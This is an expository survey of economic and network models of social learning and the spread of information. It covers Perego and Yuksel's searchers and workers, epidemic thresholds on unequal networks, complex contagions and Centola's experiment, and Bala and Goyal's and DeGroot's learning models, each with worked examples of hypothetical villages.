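η_s depends on whom a searcher meets and what those people can pass on. People turn up in meetings in proportion to their own meeting rates. Let H be the share of meetings that are with workers. After a time t, a worker's score has drifted by η_w·t and its random error has grown in proportion to √t, so the strength of the evidence relative to the noise is η_w√t. Workers have been in the village for different lengths of time, so on average they can pass on evidence of strength cη_w, where c is the average of √t.

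By the same reasoning, a searcher with meeting rate z has czη_s to offer on average. But some of it may disappear in the retelling, so the next person receives only g̃(z)η_s, where g̃(z) is at most cz. Perego and Yuksel assume that workers pass on everything, because they produced the information themselves. If G is the average of g̃(z) over all meetings, counting meetings with workers as zero, an average meeting yields cη_wH from workers and Gη_s from searchers. That total has to equal η_s itself, which gives

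η_s = cη_wH / (1 − G).

This condition and the threshold determine the equilibrium, and Perego and Yuksel prove that there is only one. They assume that meeting rates are not too high and that people do not stay too long. Otherwise G could reach 1, and information would multiply without limit as people repeated it.

### A village with two meeting rates

Suppose 80 per cent of the villagers meet others at a rate of 0.5 and 20 per cent at a rate of 1.5, and c is 0.9. The frequent meeters account for three sevenths of all meetings (0.3 out of 0.7). If they search and everyone else works, H is 4/7.

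If retelling loses no information, g̃(1.5) is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Then η_s/η_w is 0.514 / (1 − 0.579), or about 1.22, so a meeting is worth 1.22 times as much as a unit of time spent learning firsthand. The frequent meeters learn 1.5 × 1.22 = 1.83 times as fast by searching as by working, while the others would learn 0.61 times as fast by searching. Neither group would gain by switching, so this is the equilibrium.

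If half of the information is lost in retelling, g̃(1.5) is 0.675 and η_s/η_w is 0.514 / (1 − 0.289), or about 0.72. The threshold x* rises from 0.82 to 1.38. People who meet others frequently still search, but they learn only 1.09 times as fast as they would by working.

If people leave at rate δ and do not discount the future, someone who learns at speed s decides correctly with probability ½(1 + s/√(s² + 2δ)). With c = 0.9, δ is about 0.97. If η_w is 1, workers decide correctly 79 per cent of the time. The frequent meeters do so 90 per cent of the time if nothing disappears and 81 per cent if half does.

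### How searchers help and how they do harm

If everyone worked, a meeting would be worth 0.9. With perfect retelling, the searchers raise this to 1.22. They produce nothing new, but each has combined what many workers found on separate plots, and they meet people so often that others can easily learn it from them.

If half disappears, the searchers reduce the value of a meeting from 0.9 to 0.72 in stages. A searcher who learns from meetings worth 0.9 can pass on only 0.61, which lowers the average meeting to 0.77. The searchers then learn less from their meetings and have less to pass on, so the average falls to 0.74 and eventually to 0.72. Perego and Yuksel call this the noise-amplification effect and compare it to the children's game of telephone. The effect is stronger when there are fewer workers. When one searcher hears something from another, the news has passed through 1/H searchers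 on average, which is 1.75 in the example.

The searchers also harm each other. When half disappears, a frequent meeter would be right 85 per cent of the time if no one else in the village searched, rather than 81 per cent.

In this village, searchers raise the value of a meeting as long as they lose less than about 26 per cent. Between 26 and about 60 per cent, all the frequent meeters still search, although meetings would be worth more if they all worked. Above 60 per cent, searching is worth so little to them that some go back to work.

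The moderately well connected do the harm. When half disappears, anyone with a meeting rate above 1.38 learns faster by searching, but only those with a rate above 2.76 have more to pass on as searchers than as workers.

When no information is lost, this conflict goes away, and Perego and Yuksel prove that the equilibrium is the best possible for the village as a whole. People explore too little in many other models, but here searchers can pass on everything they know, so the fastest way for them to learn also gives them the most to tell others. The result depends on the population being so large that two people never draw on the same original source. In a real village, the people a searcher asks have often talked to each other, so some of what the searcher hears is repetition.

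### What happens as people meet more often

Suppose the frequent meeters meet people more often, while the other 80 per cent keep a meeting rate of 0.5. The table shows what an average meeting is worth compared with a unit of time spent working.

| Meeting rate of the frequent meeters | Share of them who search (half disappears) | Value of a meeting (half disappears) | Value of a meeting (nothing disappears) |
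|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1.4 | 100% | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 1.75 | 100% | 0.76 | 1.81 |

When no information is lost in passing it on, more meetings always help. When half is lost, the value of a meeting first falls and then recovers a little as the meeting rate rises. At a rate of 1.0, nobody finds it worthwhile to search. Above 1.11, some of the frequent meeters give up their test plots to search, so there is less original information and it is passed on more times. By a rate of about 1.4, all of the frequent meeters are searching. Beyond that, none are left to switch, and the searchers' growing ability to collect information begins to outweigh what they lose in passing it on.

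Between 1.11 and 1.4, the frequent meeters gain nothing from their extra meetings, because just enough of them search to make searching as good as working. The large village in Manso and Pourbabaee's model also stops gaining from extra contacts once some of its farmers wait for the others' results.

Perego and Yuksel prove a general version of this. They consider a series of societies, each better connected than the one before, in which meetings shift steadily from the less connected to the more connected. Along the series, the quality of social information can change direction at most once, from falling to rising. It rises throughout if no information is lost when people retell it, and falls throughout if all of it is lost, because searchers are then no use to anyone else.

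A fall in quality need not make people worse off on average, because some of them now meet others more often. But if any information is lost when people pass it on, Perego and Yuksel can always construct a better-connected society in which average welfare is lower too.

### When a planner would reverse the roles

In equilibrium the best connected people always search. A planner who could assign people to search or produce might sometimes have the very best connected produce instead.

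Suppose information cannot be passed on second-hand, so people can learn only from workers. Out of every 1,000 villagers, 899 have a meeting rate of 0.5, 100 have a rate of 2, and one person, Ama, has a rate of 10. Ama and the hundred all search. If Ama worked instead, her chance of deciding correctly would fall from 99 to 79 per cent. But 1.5 per cent of all meetings are with her, and at present the people who meet her learn nothing from her. If she had first-hand results to share, each of the hundred would decide correctly about 0.4 percentage points more often. Together they would gain about twice as much as Ama would lose. The planner would put her to work, along with about 20 of the hundred.

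The planner may want Ama, who is well connected, to work because her own gain from searching is limited, since she cannot do better than be certain. The loss to others when she searches grows in proportion to how often they meet her, so it has no limit. People who rarely meet anyone should also work, because they learn so little by searching. The planner's best arrangement can therefore have the least and the best connected working while those in between search.

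Perego and Yuksel also consider a planner who can see how confident each person is. This planner would switch some people between searching while they are unsure, when they gain most from learning quickly, and working once they are confident. According to the same result, people above a certain meeting rate should always search, which is hard to reconcile with putting Ama to work. The argument for this result treats everyone's social contribution as the same when retelling fails completely, so it leaves out how often others meet each person.

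### Why well-informed societies are easier to manipulate

Suppose someone can influence whom a small group of villagers meet, so that what the group hears leans slightly towards one answer, and nobody knows about it. Perego and Yuksel measure how far this shifts the evidence of the whole population. Workers are immune, since they do not rely on meetings. If the target is a group of searchers with meeting rate x, the shift is proportional to

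(x·g̃(x)·η_s / cη_w) × (1 − H)/H.

The first factor is large when others often meet the targets and the targets pass on most of what they hear. The second is large when few people work, because the bias then circulates among the searchers many times before fresh evidence dilutes it. These conditions also make people well informed.

In the village with two meeting rates, the first-hand evidence is the same whether retelling is perfect or loses half of it. But the same manipulation of the frequent meeters shifts opinion 3.4 times as far when retelling is perfect. Perfect retelling also brings the frequent meeters about 1.7 times as much true evidence, so the shift is twice as large relative to what they correctly know.

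More meetings have a similar effect. From the third row of the table to the last, with half disappearing, the value of a meeting rises by 6 per cent and the effect of the manipulation doubles. Perego and Yuksel prove that whenever a society becomes better connected, either the quality of its social information falls or it becomes easier to manipulate.

### When everyone has the same chance of a meeting

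Perego and Yuksel build on models in which people also pool what they know at random meetings, but everybody has the same chance of a meeting. In *Information Percolation* (2008), each person starts with some private evidence. At each meeting, a group drawn at random from the whole population share their beliefs, and each member leaves with the whole group's evidence. If two villagers with independent evidence each think a crop suits the land with probability 2/3, both leave their meeting believing it with probability 4/5.

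Knowledge spreads very quickly when people meet in pairs and pool their evidence. *Information Percolation in Segmented Markets* (Duffie, Manso and Malamud, 2012) gives the solution for such meetings. If everyone has one meeting per unit of time on average, the share of people who have pooled exactly n people's evidence at time t is e^(−t)(1 − e^(−t))^(n−1). The average person has pooled the evidence of 2.7 people by time 1 and of 55 by time 4, when only 2 per cent of people have learned nothing from others.

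In *Information Percolation with Equilibrium Search Dynamics* (Duffie, Malamud and Manso, 2009), people choose only how much effort to put into searching for others, and two people meet at a rate proportional to the product of their efforts. In equilibrium, people search as hard as they can until they have collected a certain number of signals, and then as little as they can, because each new signal is worth less than the one before. Nobody produces anything in this model, so there is no production to crowd out.

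Duffie and colleagues prove that there is never too much search in equilibrium, the opposite of what Perego and Yuksel find. People who search harder are easier for others to find and bring them more information, but they don't consider this benefit when deciding how hard to search. If searching takes effort and people can choose to make none, there is even an equilibrium in which nobody searches, because there is nobody to find. Subsidizing search with a tax on everyone who enters can make people better off. Too many people search in Perego and Yuksel's model because those who start searching stop producing information, whereas nobody produces information in the 2009 model.

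Giving everybody some free public information can do more harm than good. People then need less from each other, so they stop searching sooner and share less of what they privately know.

More search does not always lead to more sharing either. Suppose people stop searching once they have three signals, and many more of them start with two signals than with one. If those with one signal search harder, they meet more of the people with two. After sharing, both have three signals and stop searching, which leaves fewer well-informed people for the remaining searchers to find.

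### When the well connected have more reason to learn

In later work, Duffie, Malamud and Manso (2014) drop the assumption that everyone has the same chance of a meeting. They study segmented markets, where traders meet in pairs to buy and sell an asset of unknown value and some groups trade more often than others. Each trader can gather information before trading begins. When two traders meet, their bids reveal what they believe, so here too information spreads from meeting to meeting.

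Traders gather more information when others do if there are enough rounds of trading, but they can gather less if there are few. The 2012 talk gives an example with two groups of sellers, in which the faster group starts to trade even more often. Buyers then learn faster from their trades, which affects the slower sellers in two ways. These sellers have a reason to gather more information, because they do not want to face well-informed buyers while knowing little themselves. But they also lower their prices to avoid missing a sale, which makes information less useful to them. In a short market the second effect is stronger, and in some cases nobody gathers any information.

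Well-connected people can also gather the most information. Glode and Opp, in *Over-the-Counter versus Limit-Order Markets*, find that in markets where traders deal with each other directly, a few well-connected core traders gain more from acquiring expertise. Perego and Yuksel find the opposite, and in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, core agents explore less than peripheral ones.

What people use the information for probably explains much of the difference. A trader can profit from the same expertise in every deal, so expertise is worth more to traders with many counterparties. A villager makes a single decision, however many people they know, so connections affect only how easily they can learn from others. A farmer is more like the villager, unless the farmer also buys and sells other people's crops.

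### When people copy better methods

Perego and Yuksel relate their model to two 2014 theories of economic growth, Lucas and Moll's *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* and Perla and Tonetti's *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth*. In these theories, firms search among other firms for better technology than their own, and a firm benefits from finding a single more productive one. A villager, by contrast, has to combine many people's uncertain evidence about the same question.

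Van Vlokhoven (2023), in *Diffusion of ideas in networks with endogenous search*, models this kind of copying on a network. Agents can pay to learn from their direct contacts, and they gain more from more productive contacts. Each agent learns if their productivity is below a threshold that depends on their position in the network. In the model, denser networks have higher productivity and less inequality on average.

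In van Vlokhoven's model, the density of the network does not change the share of agents who learn. This differs from Perego and Yuksel's model, where better connections can do harm by drawing people away from producing information. Van Vlokhoven attributes the rise in productivity to the gains from learning, which differ less between agents in a denser network. In a sparse network, an unproductive firm may have little to gain from learning because all its contacts are unproductive too, while another firm has an excellent contact to copy. With more links, fewer firms have only unproductive contacts.

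It also matters how easily information can be retold. When a firm copies a better method, other firms can see how well it works there and copy it in turn. It may not matter to them that the method came from somebody else. Second-hand evidence about a crop is harder to pass on, because the listener cannot check it against the plots it came from. Perego and Yuksel find that with perfect retelling, better connections always improve the quality of social information, which is consistent with van Vlokhoven's result.

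## How unequal degrees change the spread of information

Most of the models so far deal with who makes a discovery. Once someone has made one, how far the news spreads depends on how many contacts people have and how unequal those numbers are.

In two large hypothetical villages, farmers have an average of four contacts. In the equal village, every farmer has four. In the unequal village, 90 per cent of the farmers have two contacts each and the other 10 per cent, the hubs, have 22. In both villages, who is linked to whom is random.

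### Why links lead to hubs

In the unequal village, one farmer in ten is a hub, but if we pick a link at random and follow it to a random end, we reach a hub 55 per cent of the time. Out of every ten farmers, nine have two links each, which makes 18 link ends, and the hub has 22, so hubs hold 22 of every 40 ends.

A random link leads to an agent with k links with probability k·p_k/⟨k⟩, where p_k is the share of agents with k links and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. The same weighting appeared in Perego and Yuksel's model, where people turn up in meetings in proportion to their meeting rates.

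The average farmer in the unequal village has four contacts, but the average contact has 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 22 = 13 contacts. The general formula is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average squared degree. This ratio is larger than ⟨k⟩ whenever degrees differ. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, which is known as the friendship paradox.

### When news takes off

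Suppose each farmer who hears the news has one chance to pass it on to each contact, and succeeds with probability T. A farmer who heard it through one link can pass it on through the others. The average number of these onward links is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, which is 3 in the equal village and 12 in the unequal one. Each newly informed farmer therefore informs 3T others on average in the first village and 12T in the second. If this number is below 1, the news dies out. If it is above 1, the news can reach a sizeable share of the village. The threshold is

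T_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩),

which is 0.333 in the equal village and 0.083 in the unequal one.

Newman derived the formula in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002) for diseases that people catch only once. If we mark every link along which the disease would pass, the outbreak consists of everyone we can reach from the first case along marked links. A large outbreak is possible only if the marked links form a giant component. In an Erdős–Rényi network, such as the one in Manso and Pourbabaee's model, this requires an average of more than one marked link per person.

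Newman checked the formula with simulated outbreaks among 100,000 people, most of whom had few contacts. For one such network, the formula gave a threshold of 0.329 and the simulations gave about 0.32. A standard model in which everybody mixes with everybody predicted 0.558 for the same average number of contacts.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had already found an extreme case in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). In a scale-free network, the share of agents with k links falls as a power of k, slowly enough that a few agents have a very large number of links. In the 2001 paper's networks, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls to zero. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), this happens whenever the exponent of the power law is below 3.

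Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why computer viruses survive for months but infect very few machines. In their model, a machine can catch a virus again after someone has removed it, and λ is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of removal. In a scale-free network, hubs keep a weak virus alive at a low level. With an average of six links per machine, the model's approximate formula gives an infected share of about 7 per cent at λ = 0.1 and only 0.25 per cent at λ = 0.05. If every machine had six links, the virus would die out at both values.

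### How far it gets

To find out how many farmers hear the news, let v be the probability that a given link does not bring it. A farmer with k links misses the news with probability v^k. A link fails either because the contact does not pass the news on, or because the contact has not heard it from anyone else. In the unequal village, this gives

v = 1 − T + T(0.45v + 0.55v²¹).

At T = 0.2, v is about 0.889. A farmer with two contacts misses the news with probability 0.889² (79 per cent), and a hub with probability 0.889²² (8 per cent). A large outbreak therefore reaches 28 per cent of the village. The table shows the results for other values of T.

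| Chance that a link passes the news on | Equal village: share reached | Unequal village: share reached | Farmers with two contacts | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 7% | 4% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 28% | 21% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 41% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 52% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 63% | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 91% | 90% | nearly 100% |

News reaches more people in the unequal village when T is below about 0.39, and more people in the equal village when T is above that. Hubs help news start spreading when T is low because each has many chances to pass it on. But nearly all the hubs already hear the news at T = 0.2, so raising T further informs few more of them, and the other farmers still have only two chances each to hear it. More than half of the link ends in the unequal village belong to hubs, and most of these are redundant once news travels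 easily.

Even above the threshold, a finding may not spread widely. In Newman's model, the chance that news from a random person spreads widely equals the share of people it reaches when it does. At T = 0.2, that chance is 28 per cent in the unequal village and zero in the equal village, where on average three farmers learn of a finding, including the one who made it.

News that starts with a hub takes off with probability 92 per cent, against 21 per cent for news that starts with a farmer who has two contacts, so it can matter a great deal who hears first. In the exploration models with fixed links, hubs often leave the exploring to others, so discoveries tend to start with farmers whose news is less likely to take off. Several independent discoveries can make up for this. If ten farmers, each with two contacts, independently make the same discovery, the chance that at least one of their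 reports takes off is about 90 per cent.

### When hubs are busy

These results assume that a hub is as likely to tell each contact as a farmer with only two contacts is, but hubs may not have time for that. Newman considers the case in which the probability of passing news to a given contact is inversely proportional to a person's number of contacts. Each person then tells at most one contact on average, and sometimes that is the person they heard it from. The news therefore cannot spread widely in any network of this kind, however unequal.

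Even partial limits on hubs' time can raise the threshold substantially. If hubs in the unequal village are only a quarter as likely as other farmers to tell each contact, it rises from 0.083 to 0.30, nearly as high as in the equal village. So we would need to know how many of their contacts hubs talk to before concluding that they help weak news spread.

People also differ in how readily they learn. Allan, Cowlishaw and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous individuals impede the establishment of cultures in animal groups*, simulated the spread of a new behaviour through the observed networks of raccoons, dogs, baboons, lizards and birds, with 22 to 82 animals in each. They varied how much the animals differed in their tendency to learn from others. Greater differences reduced the spread, but only for behaviours of intermediate difficulty. Easy behaviours reached every animal anyway, and very difficult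 ones reached hardly any.

### When people can change their minds

Farmers usually remember a fact once they hear it, but they can give up a new crop after adopting it. Jackson and Rogers (2006), in *Relating Network Structure to Diffusion Properties through Stochastic Dominance*, study behaviour that people can give up, using the type of model that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied to computer viruses. People adopt at a rate proportional to the number of their contacts who have adopted, and they drop the behaviour at random. Here λ is the adoption rate per adopting contact divided by the rate of dropping the behaviour. The behaviour can persist only if λ is above ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, which is 0.25 in the equal village and 0.077 in the unequal one.

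Jackson and Rogers prove that giving people more links raises adoption, as long as the network with fewer links already sustains some. Making degrees more unequal while keeping the average the same always raises θ, the chance that a random contact has adopted, but it can lower the share of all people who have adopted. In their example, everyone has three links at first, and two thirds of people adopt at λ = 1. If half instead have two links and half have four, θ rises from 0.667 to 0.679, but the share of adopters falls to 0.654.

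The share of adopters is λ⟨k⟩θ(1 − θ), which rises until θ reaches one half, then falls. Making degrees more unequal therefore increases adoption when the behaviour is rare and decreases it when the behaviour is common. Jackson and Rogers prove a reversal of this kind for a family of degree distributions that ranges from scale-free networks to networks in which newcomers choose their contacts at random.

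The two villages fit the pattern. At λ = 0.2, nobody in the equal village keeps the crop in the long run, but about 20 per cent of people in the unequal village do. At λ = 1, 75 per cent keep it in the equal village and 65 per cent in the unequal one.

### Learning from what others earn

In these models, people adopt a behaviour from others without considering whether it benefits them. In Lamberson's *Social Learning in Social Networks*, farmers choose between an old crop and a new one by comparing their expected earnings. Each farmer starts with an estimate of how much more the new crop earns. Every season, the farmer combines this initial estimate with what adopting contacts earned in the previous season, and plants the new crop if the result is above zero. Farmers do not plant it just to learn about it, so there is no free riding, and they remember only the previous season's earnings.

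In one of Lamberson's examples, the new crop earns 3 more than the old one on average, but farmers' initial estimates of the difference average −3. Only about one farmer in 700 is optimistic enough to plant it at first. If everyone has the same number of contacts, almost nobody ever takes up the crop unless something pushes adoption above 34.3 per cent, in which case it climbs to 98.6 per cent. In a scale-free network with the same average number of contacts, adoption settles at 49.6 per cent from any starting point.

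In this network too, the best connected farmers help the crop get started. They have so many contacts that a few adopters among those contacts are enough to overcome their pessimism, and other farmers then learn from them. But about 70 per cent of farmers have only one contact, which limits how far the crop eventually spreads. By the paper's formulas, 31 per cent of these farmers plant the crop in the long run, compared with 85 per cent of those with two contacts and nearly everyone with four or more.

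There is no general rule for how unequal degrees affect this kind of learning, because the effect can depend on how many people have already adopted. Extra links can even reduce adoption. Suppose a new crop earns 1 more than the alternative on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and farmers' initial estimates of this gain average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The crop is planted by 84 per cent of farmers who see no adopters, but by only 81 per cent of those who see one, because a single bad harvest puts some of them off. Among those who see four, the share is 89 per cent. Lamberson shows that the problem disappears if farmers remember enough past seasons.

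Jackson and Rogers, like Lamberson, use a mean-field approximation, which treats each person's contacts as an average sample of everybody's contacts. Sadler (2016), in *Diffusion Games*, works with the actual links and finds that chance affects the long-run outcome, that some people may remain isolated, and that the probability of a large cascade depends on who adopts early. The approximation hides these effects. In a real village, Lamberson's hubs would not always rescue the crop, since a hub might by chance have none of the few optimistic contacts that the approximation gives it.

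### When one contact is not enough

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple from complex contagions. In a simple contagion, such as a disease or a football score, contact with one source can be enough. A complex contagion requires contact with at least two different sources, so hearing twice from the same person isn't enough. Centola and Macy give four possible reasons why people may need more than one source. A behaviour may be more valuable when others do it too, a claim may be hard to believe until several people confirm it, people may fear disapproval for acting alone, or excitement may build in a crowd.

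Which links are useful depends on the type of contagion. In a simple contagion, a long tie, which connects people who are otherwise far apart, gives the news a shortcut. For a complex contagion, suppose farmers form a large ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and each plants the new crop after two contacts have done so. If two neighboring farmers start, the next farmer on each side is linked to both and follows. The crop then spreads around the ring, reaching two more farmers each round.

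If a link across the ring replaces one of these local links, the farmer at the far end has only one adopting contact and does not adopt the crop. Starting the crop there takes three links, two to convince a first farmer and a third to help convince that farmer's neighbour. Centola and Macy call this number of links the width of a bridge. Removing local links to build the shortcut can also stop the crop from travelling around the ring, because the bridge between neighbouring groups of farmers is exactly three links wide. If the farmers had ten contacts each, the bridges would be 15 links wide, with some links to spare.

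Everyone in this ring has the same degree, so we use the two villages to see how hubs affect adoption. Suppose 5 per cent of the farmers, chosen at random, plant the crop at the start, and others follow once two of their contacts have. Only about 7 per cent ever plant it in the equal village, compared with about 43 per cent in the unequal village, where a hub with 22 contacts can easily have two adopters among them. If 12 per cent plant at the start, everyone in the equal village eventually plants the crop, but only half of the unequal village does, because most farmers there have just two contacts and need both to adopt.

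Centola and Macy point out that people who have not adopted may also have an influence. Suppose farmers follow only when half of their contacts have adopted. A hub then needs 11 adopters, and almost no hubs follow, so hubs can be the last to change what they do even though they hear news first. If 5 per cent of farmers plant at the start, the unequal village ends up at 19 per cent, and if 12 per cent do, it ends up at 40 per cent. The result for the equal village is the same as before, because each farmer there has four contacts and still needs two adopters.

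### Centola's experiment

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the effect of clustering on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and could not contact them. In six trials, Centola randomly assigned people either to a clustered network, where buddies tended to share buddies, or to a random network, where few did. The networks had 98, 128 or 144 members, and everyone in a network had the same number of buddies, either six or eight.

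The behaviour was joining an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see. A randomly chosen member sent the first messages, and whenever someone joined, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Each trial ran for three weeks.

On average, 53.77 per cent of members joined in the clustered networks and 38.26 per cent in the random ones. The behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second message than after the first. A third message raised the likelihood by a smaller amount, and further messages had no significant effect, though few people received that many.

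Because everyone had the same degree, the design isolates the effect of clustering well but cannot show the effect of unequal degrees. The results also do not support a strict threshold of two messages. The first people to join could have received only one message, and the 38 per cent of people in the random networks who joined could not have done so if everybody had needed two.

### A little noise makes long ties useful again

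In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) note that in studies of social contagion, many people adopt after contact with a single adopter, and one more adopter raises the rate less than fivefold. In their model, they therefore let people adopt below the threshold with a small probability q per round.

The model starts with the ring in which each person has four contacts, keeps the links between immediate neighbours, and replaces the others with random long ties. If people always needed two adopting contacts, the behaviour would not spread through the whole network. If people occasionally adopt after only one contact has, it spreads slowly along the ring until a long stretch of people have adopted. Some distant people then have long ties to two adopters in this stretch, which is enough for them to adopt too.

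In a population of a million, a stretch of 1,000 adopters has about 2,000 long ties, and about two people will each be at the end of two of them. If q is 1 in 100, the stretch takes about 50,000 rounds to grow that long. After that, new stretches start in many places at once. In the ring with only local links, the behaviour needs at least 250,000 rounds to reach everyone. Eckles and colleagues prove that long ties speed up the spread in large populations when q is well above 1/√n, where n is the population, which is 1 in 1,000 for a million people.

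When q is much smaller, replacing local links slows the spread, as Centola and Macy argued. The result also requires some inertia. If people reconsider at every round and drop the behaviour whenever fewer than two contacts share it, the early adopters soon give up and the stretch never forms. When Eckles and colleagues simulated the spread of such behaviours on hundreds of real social networks, adding random links reduced the time to spread more than adding links between people who already shared a contact. The abstract of *How network structure impacts socially reinforced diffusion?* likewise reports that even a low probability of adopting after a single contact favours random networks over clustered ones.

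A later statement of the opposing view, *Complex contagions* (2022), accepts that wide bridges can also cover long distances, for example between groups of friends on social media. The remaining disagreement is about how often people act on a single contact. Centola's participants did so often enough to spread the forum through more than a third of the random networks, but it still spread further in the clustered ones. The theorem is about very large populations and long periods, whereas Centola's networks had fewer than 150 members and ran for three weeks.

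### What a contact's own contacts are worth

In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's 2021 model, each person decides once, at a random time, whether to adopt a product. Nobody adopts a bad product, so anyone who sees an adopter among their contacts adopts it too. The others decide whether to pay to inspect it, and they are less willing to do so the more of their contacts they would have expected to adopt by then if the product were good. A person's decision therefore depends on whom their contacts observe as well as on how many contacts they have.

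Suppose there is an even chance that the product is good, and the burden of inspecting it is spread evenly across people between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of a good product. When the product is good, the last person to consider it has a 50 per cent chance of seeing an adopter if their only contact observes nobody. The chance is 59 per cent if that contact observes someone, who observes someone else, and so on without end, and 75 per cent if the last person has two contacts who observe nobody. A second contact therefore raises the chance more than an endless chain behind the first does. But a contact who observes several people can be much more likely to have adopted. If everybody observes five others, the chance that a given contact has adopted by the time the last person considers the product is 83 per cent.

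Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that, under a mild condition on how inspection costs vary, people in large networks with one-way links learn better when they or their contacts have more links. When links run both ways, the friendship paradox also improves learning, since a typical contact has more links than a typical person.

In the unequal village, having better contacts makes up for only part of what most farmers lose by having fewer. By the paper's formulas, a given contact there has a 36 per cent chance of having adopted a good crop by the halfway point, against 30 per cent in the equal village. But a farmer with two contacts in the unequal village has only a 59 per cent chance of having seen an adopter by then, compared with 76 per cent for a farmer with four contacts in the equal village. Hubs are almost certain to have seen one.

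Clustering leaves these farmers slightly worse off. If each farmer's four contacts in the equal village form two linked pairs, the 76 per cent falls to 70. This is because a farmer needs only one contact to inspect the crop, and two contacts who watch each other both become discouraged when neither has adopted. People who wrongly treat linked contacts as independent do even worse, because they expect more adopters than they see and become too pessimistic.

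Even a very large group can miss a good product if everyone is linked to everyone, as in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's later model, but not if the network stays sparse as the number of contacts per person grows. However, the harm from clustering depends on adoption proving that the product is good. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also find that links between a person's contacts may improve learning when people sometimes adopt a low-quality product.

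## When a few are heard by many: influence and the truth

Diffusion models show how far a finding travels, but the finding may be wrong. A hub can spread a mistake as widely as a correct finding. Whether a group ends up believing the truth depends on who listens to whom, what people pass on, and whether they think about where it came from.

### The royal family

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, model people who choose between options each season and see the results of their own and their neighbours' choices. These people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but always pick the option that looks best for the coming season, so they never try an option just to learn about it. They learn only from results and infer nothing from which options their neighbours choose.

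If everyone can learn from everyone else at least indirectly, they all earn the same in the long run. If Kofi can see that Ama's crop does better than his, he eventually switches to it. So if anyone settles on the worse crop for good, everyone does.

In Bala and Goyal's example of how this can happen, infinitely many farmers live along a line. The old crop succeeds half the time, while the new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it is good and 40 per cent if it is bad, so no single harvest can prove which it is. Each farmer sees the neighbour on either side and the same five farmers, the "royal family". The new crop is good, and everyone initially believes this with probability 0.65, so they all plant it in the first season.

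A farmer who sees two more failures than successes lowers this belief to 0.45 and goes back to the old crop. If all five royals fail in the first season, every farmer sees at least five failures and at most three successes, so the whole line gives up the new crop at once. Nobody grows it again, so no new evidence can appear. The chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, however many farmers there are. Sixty per cent of the farmers had a good harvest that season, which would have settled the question if anyone could have seen every harvest.

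Without the royal family, an infinite line of farmers always finds the truth. A given farmer has a one in three chance of never having more failures than successes with the new crop, so the chance that this is true of a farmer and both neighbours is 1 in 27. The farmer in the middle then never becomes less hopeful than at the start and never stops planting the crop. The neighbours keep seeing good results, and the crop spreads from there. Results in groups of three that do not overlap are independent. Among 300 farmers, the chance that none of the 100 such groups has a run like this is about 2 per cent. Among 3,000 farmers it is practically zero.

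The extra links to the royals therefore leave the farmers worse off. Each farmer has more information than before, but much of it is the same information everyone else has, so their mistakes are no longer independent.

### When one success settles the question

A star also has a hub that everybody watches, yet in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model the farmers in a very large star can be certain to discover a good crop. The royals' bad luck does harm because it outweighs any good luck a farmer can have locally. In this model, a single success proves that the crop is good, so no number of failures can outweigh it.

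Suppose a good crop succeeds only one season in a hundred, but a single success proves that it is good. If 1,000 farmers each plant it once, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 0.004 per cent. Whoever succeeds goes on planting it, and sooner or later the neighbours see another success and do the same. Once the news reaches a royal and that royal has a success, the whole line knows, so in this case the royal family speeds up the spread of the truth.

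Bala and Goyal prove a more general version, in which successes do not have to be conclusive as long as a single harvest can be good enough to outweigh any given amount of bad news. Infinitely many farmers must also start out willing to plant, and their neighbourhoods must overlap only in the royals. Learning also succeeds under the much stronger assumption that people's initial beliefs vary so widely that some farmer is almost certain from the start that the crop is good, and keeps planting whatever the royals' results are.

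Conclusive successes help only if enough people plant. Bala and Goyal's farmers all plant in the first season because it looks profitable. Farmers who think ahead may instead wait for each other to plant. A core-periphery network with too many core agents can therefore miss a good crop even though nobody misreads the evidence.

### Averaging opinions

People often share opinions instead of results. Suppose every farmer in the village estimates how much fertilizer pineapple needs. The estimates are right on average, but each has its own random error. The farmers then talk and, like the people in Risco's model, follow the DeGroot rule (named after the statistician Morris DeGroot), averaging the latest estimates in every round.

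If T_ij is the weight that farmer i gives to farmer j, and p_j(t) is farmer j's estimate after t rounds, then

p_i(t) = T_i1·p_1(t − 1) + T_i2·p_2(t − 1) + … + T_in·p_n(t − 1),

where each farmer's weights add up to 1. If everyone listens to everyone else at least indirectly, and at least one farmer gives some weight to their own estimate, all the estimates converge on the same number. That number is a weighted average of the initial estimates. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, work out what these weights, which measure each person's influence, imply for the accuracy of the final estimate.

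To find the weights, imagine starting the process one round later. The estimates after the first round must lead to the same final number as the original ones, so the same weights s must work for both. This requires

s_j = s_1·T_1j + s_2·T_2j + … + s_n·T_nj.

A person's influence is therefore the sum of their listeners' influence, weighted by how much attention each listener gives them.

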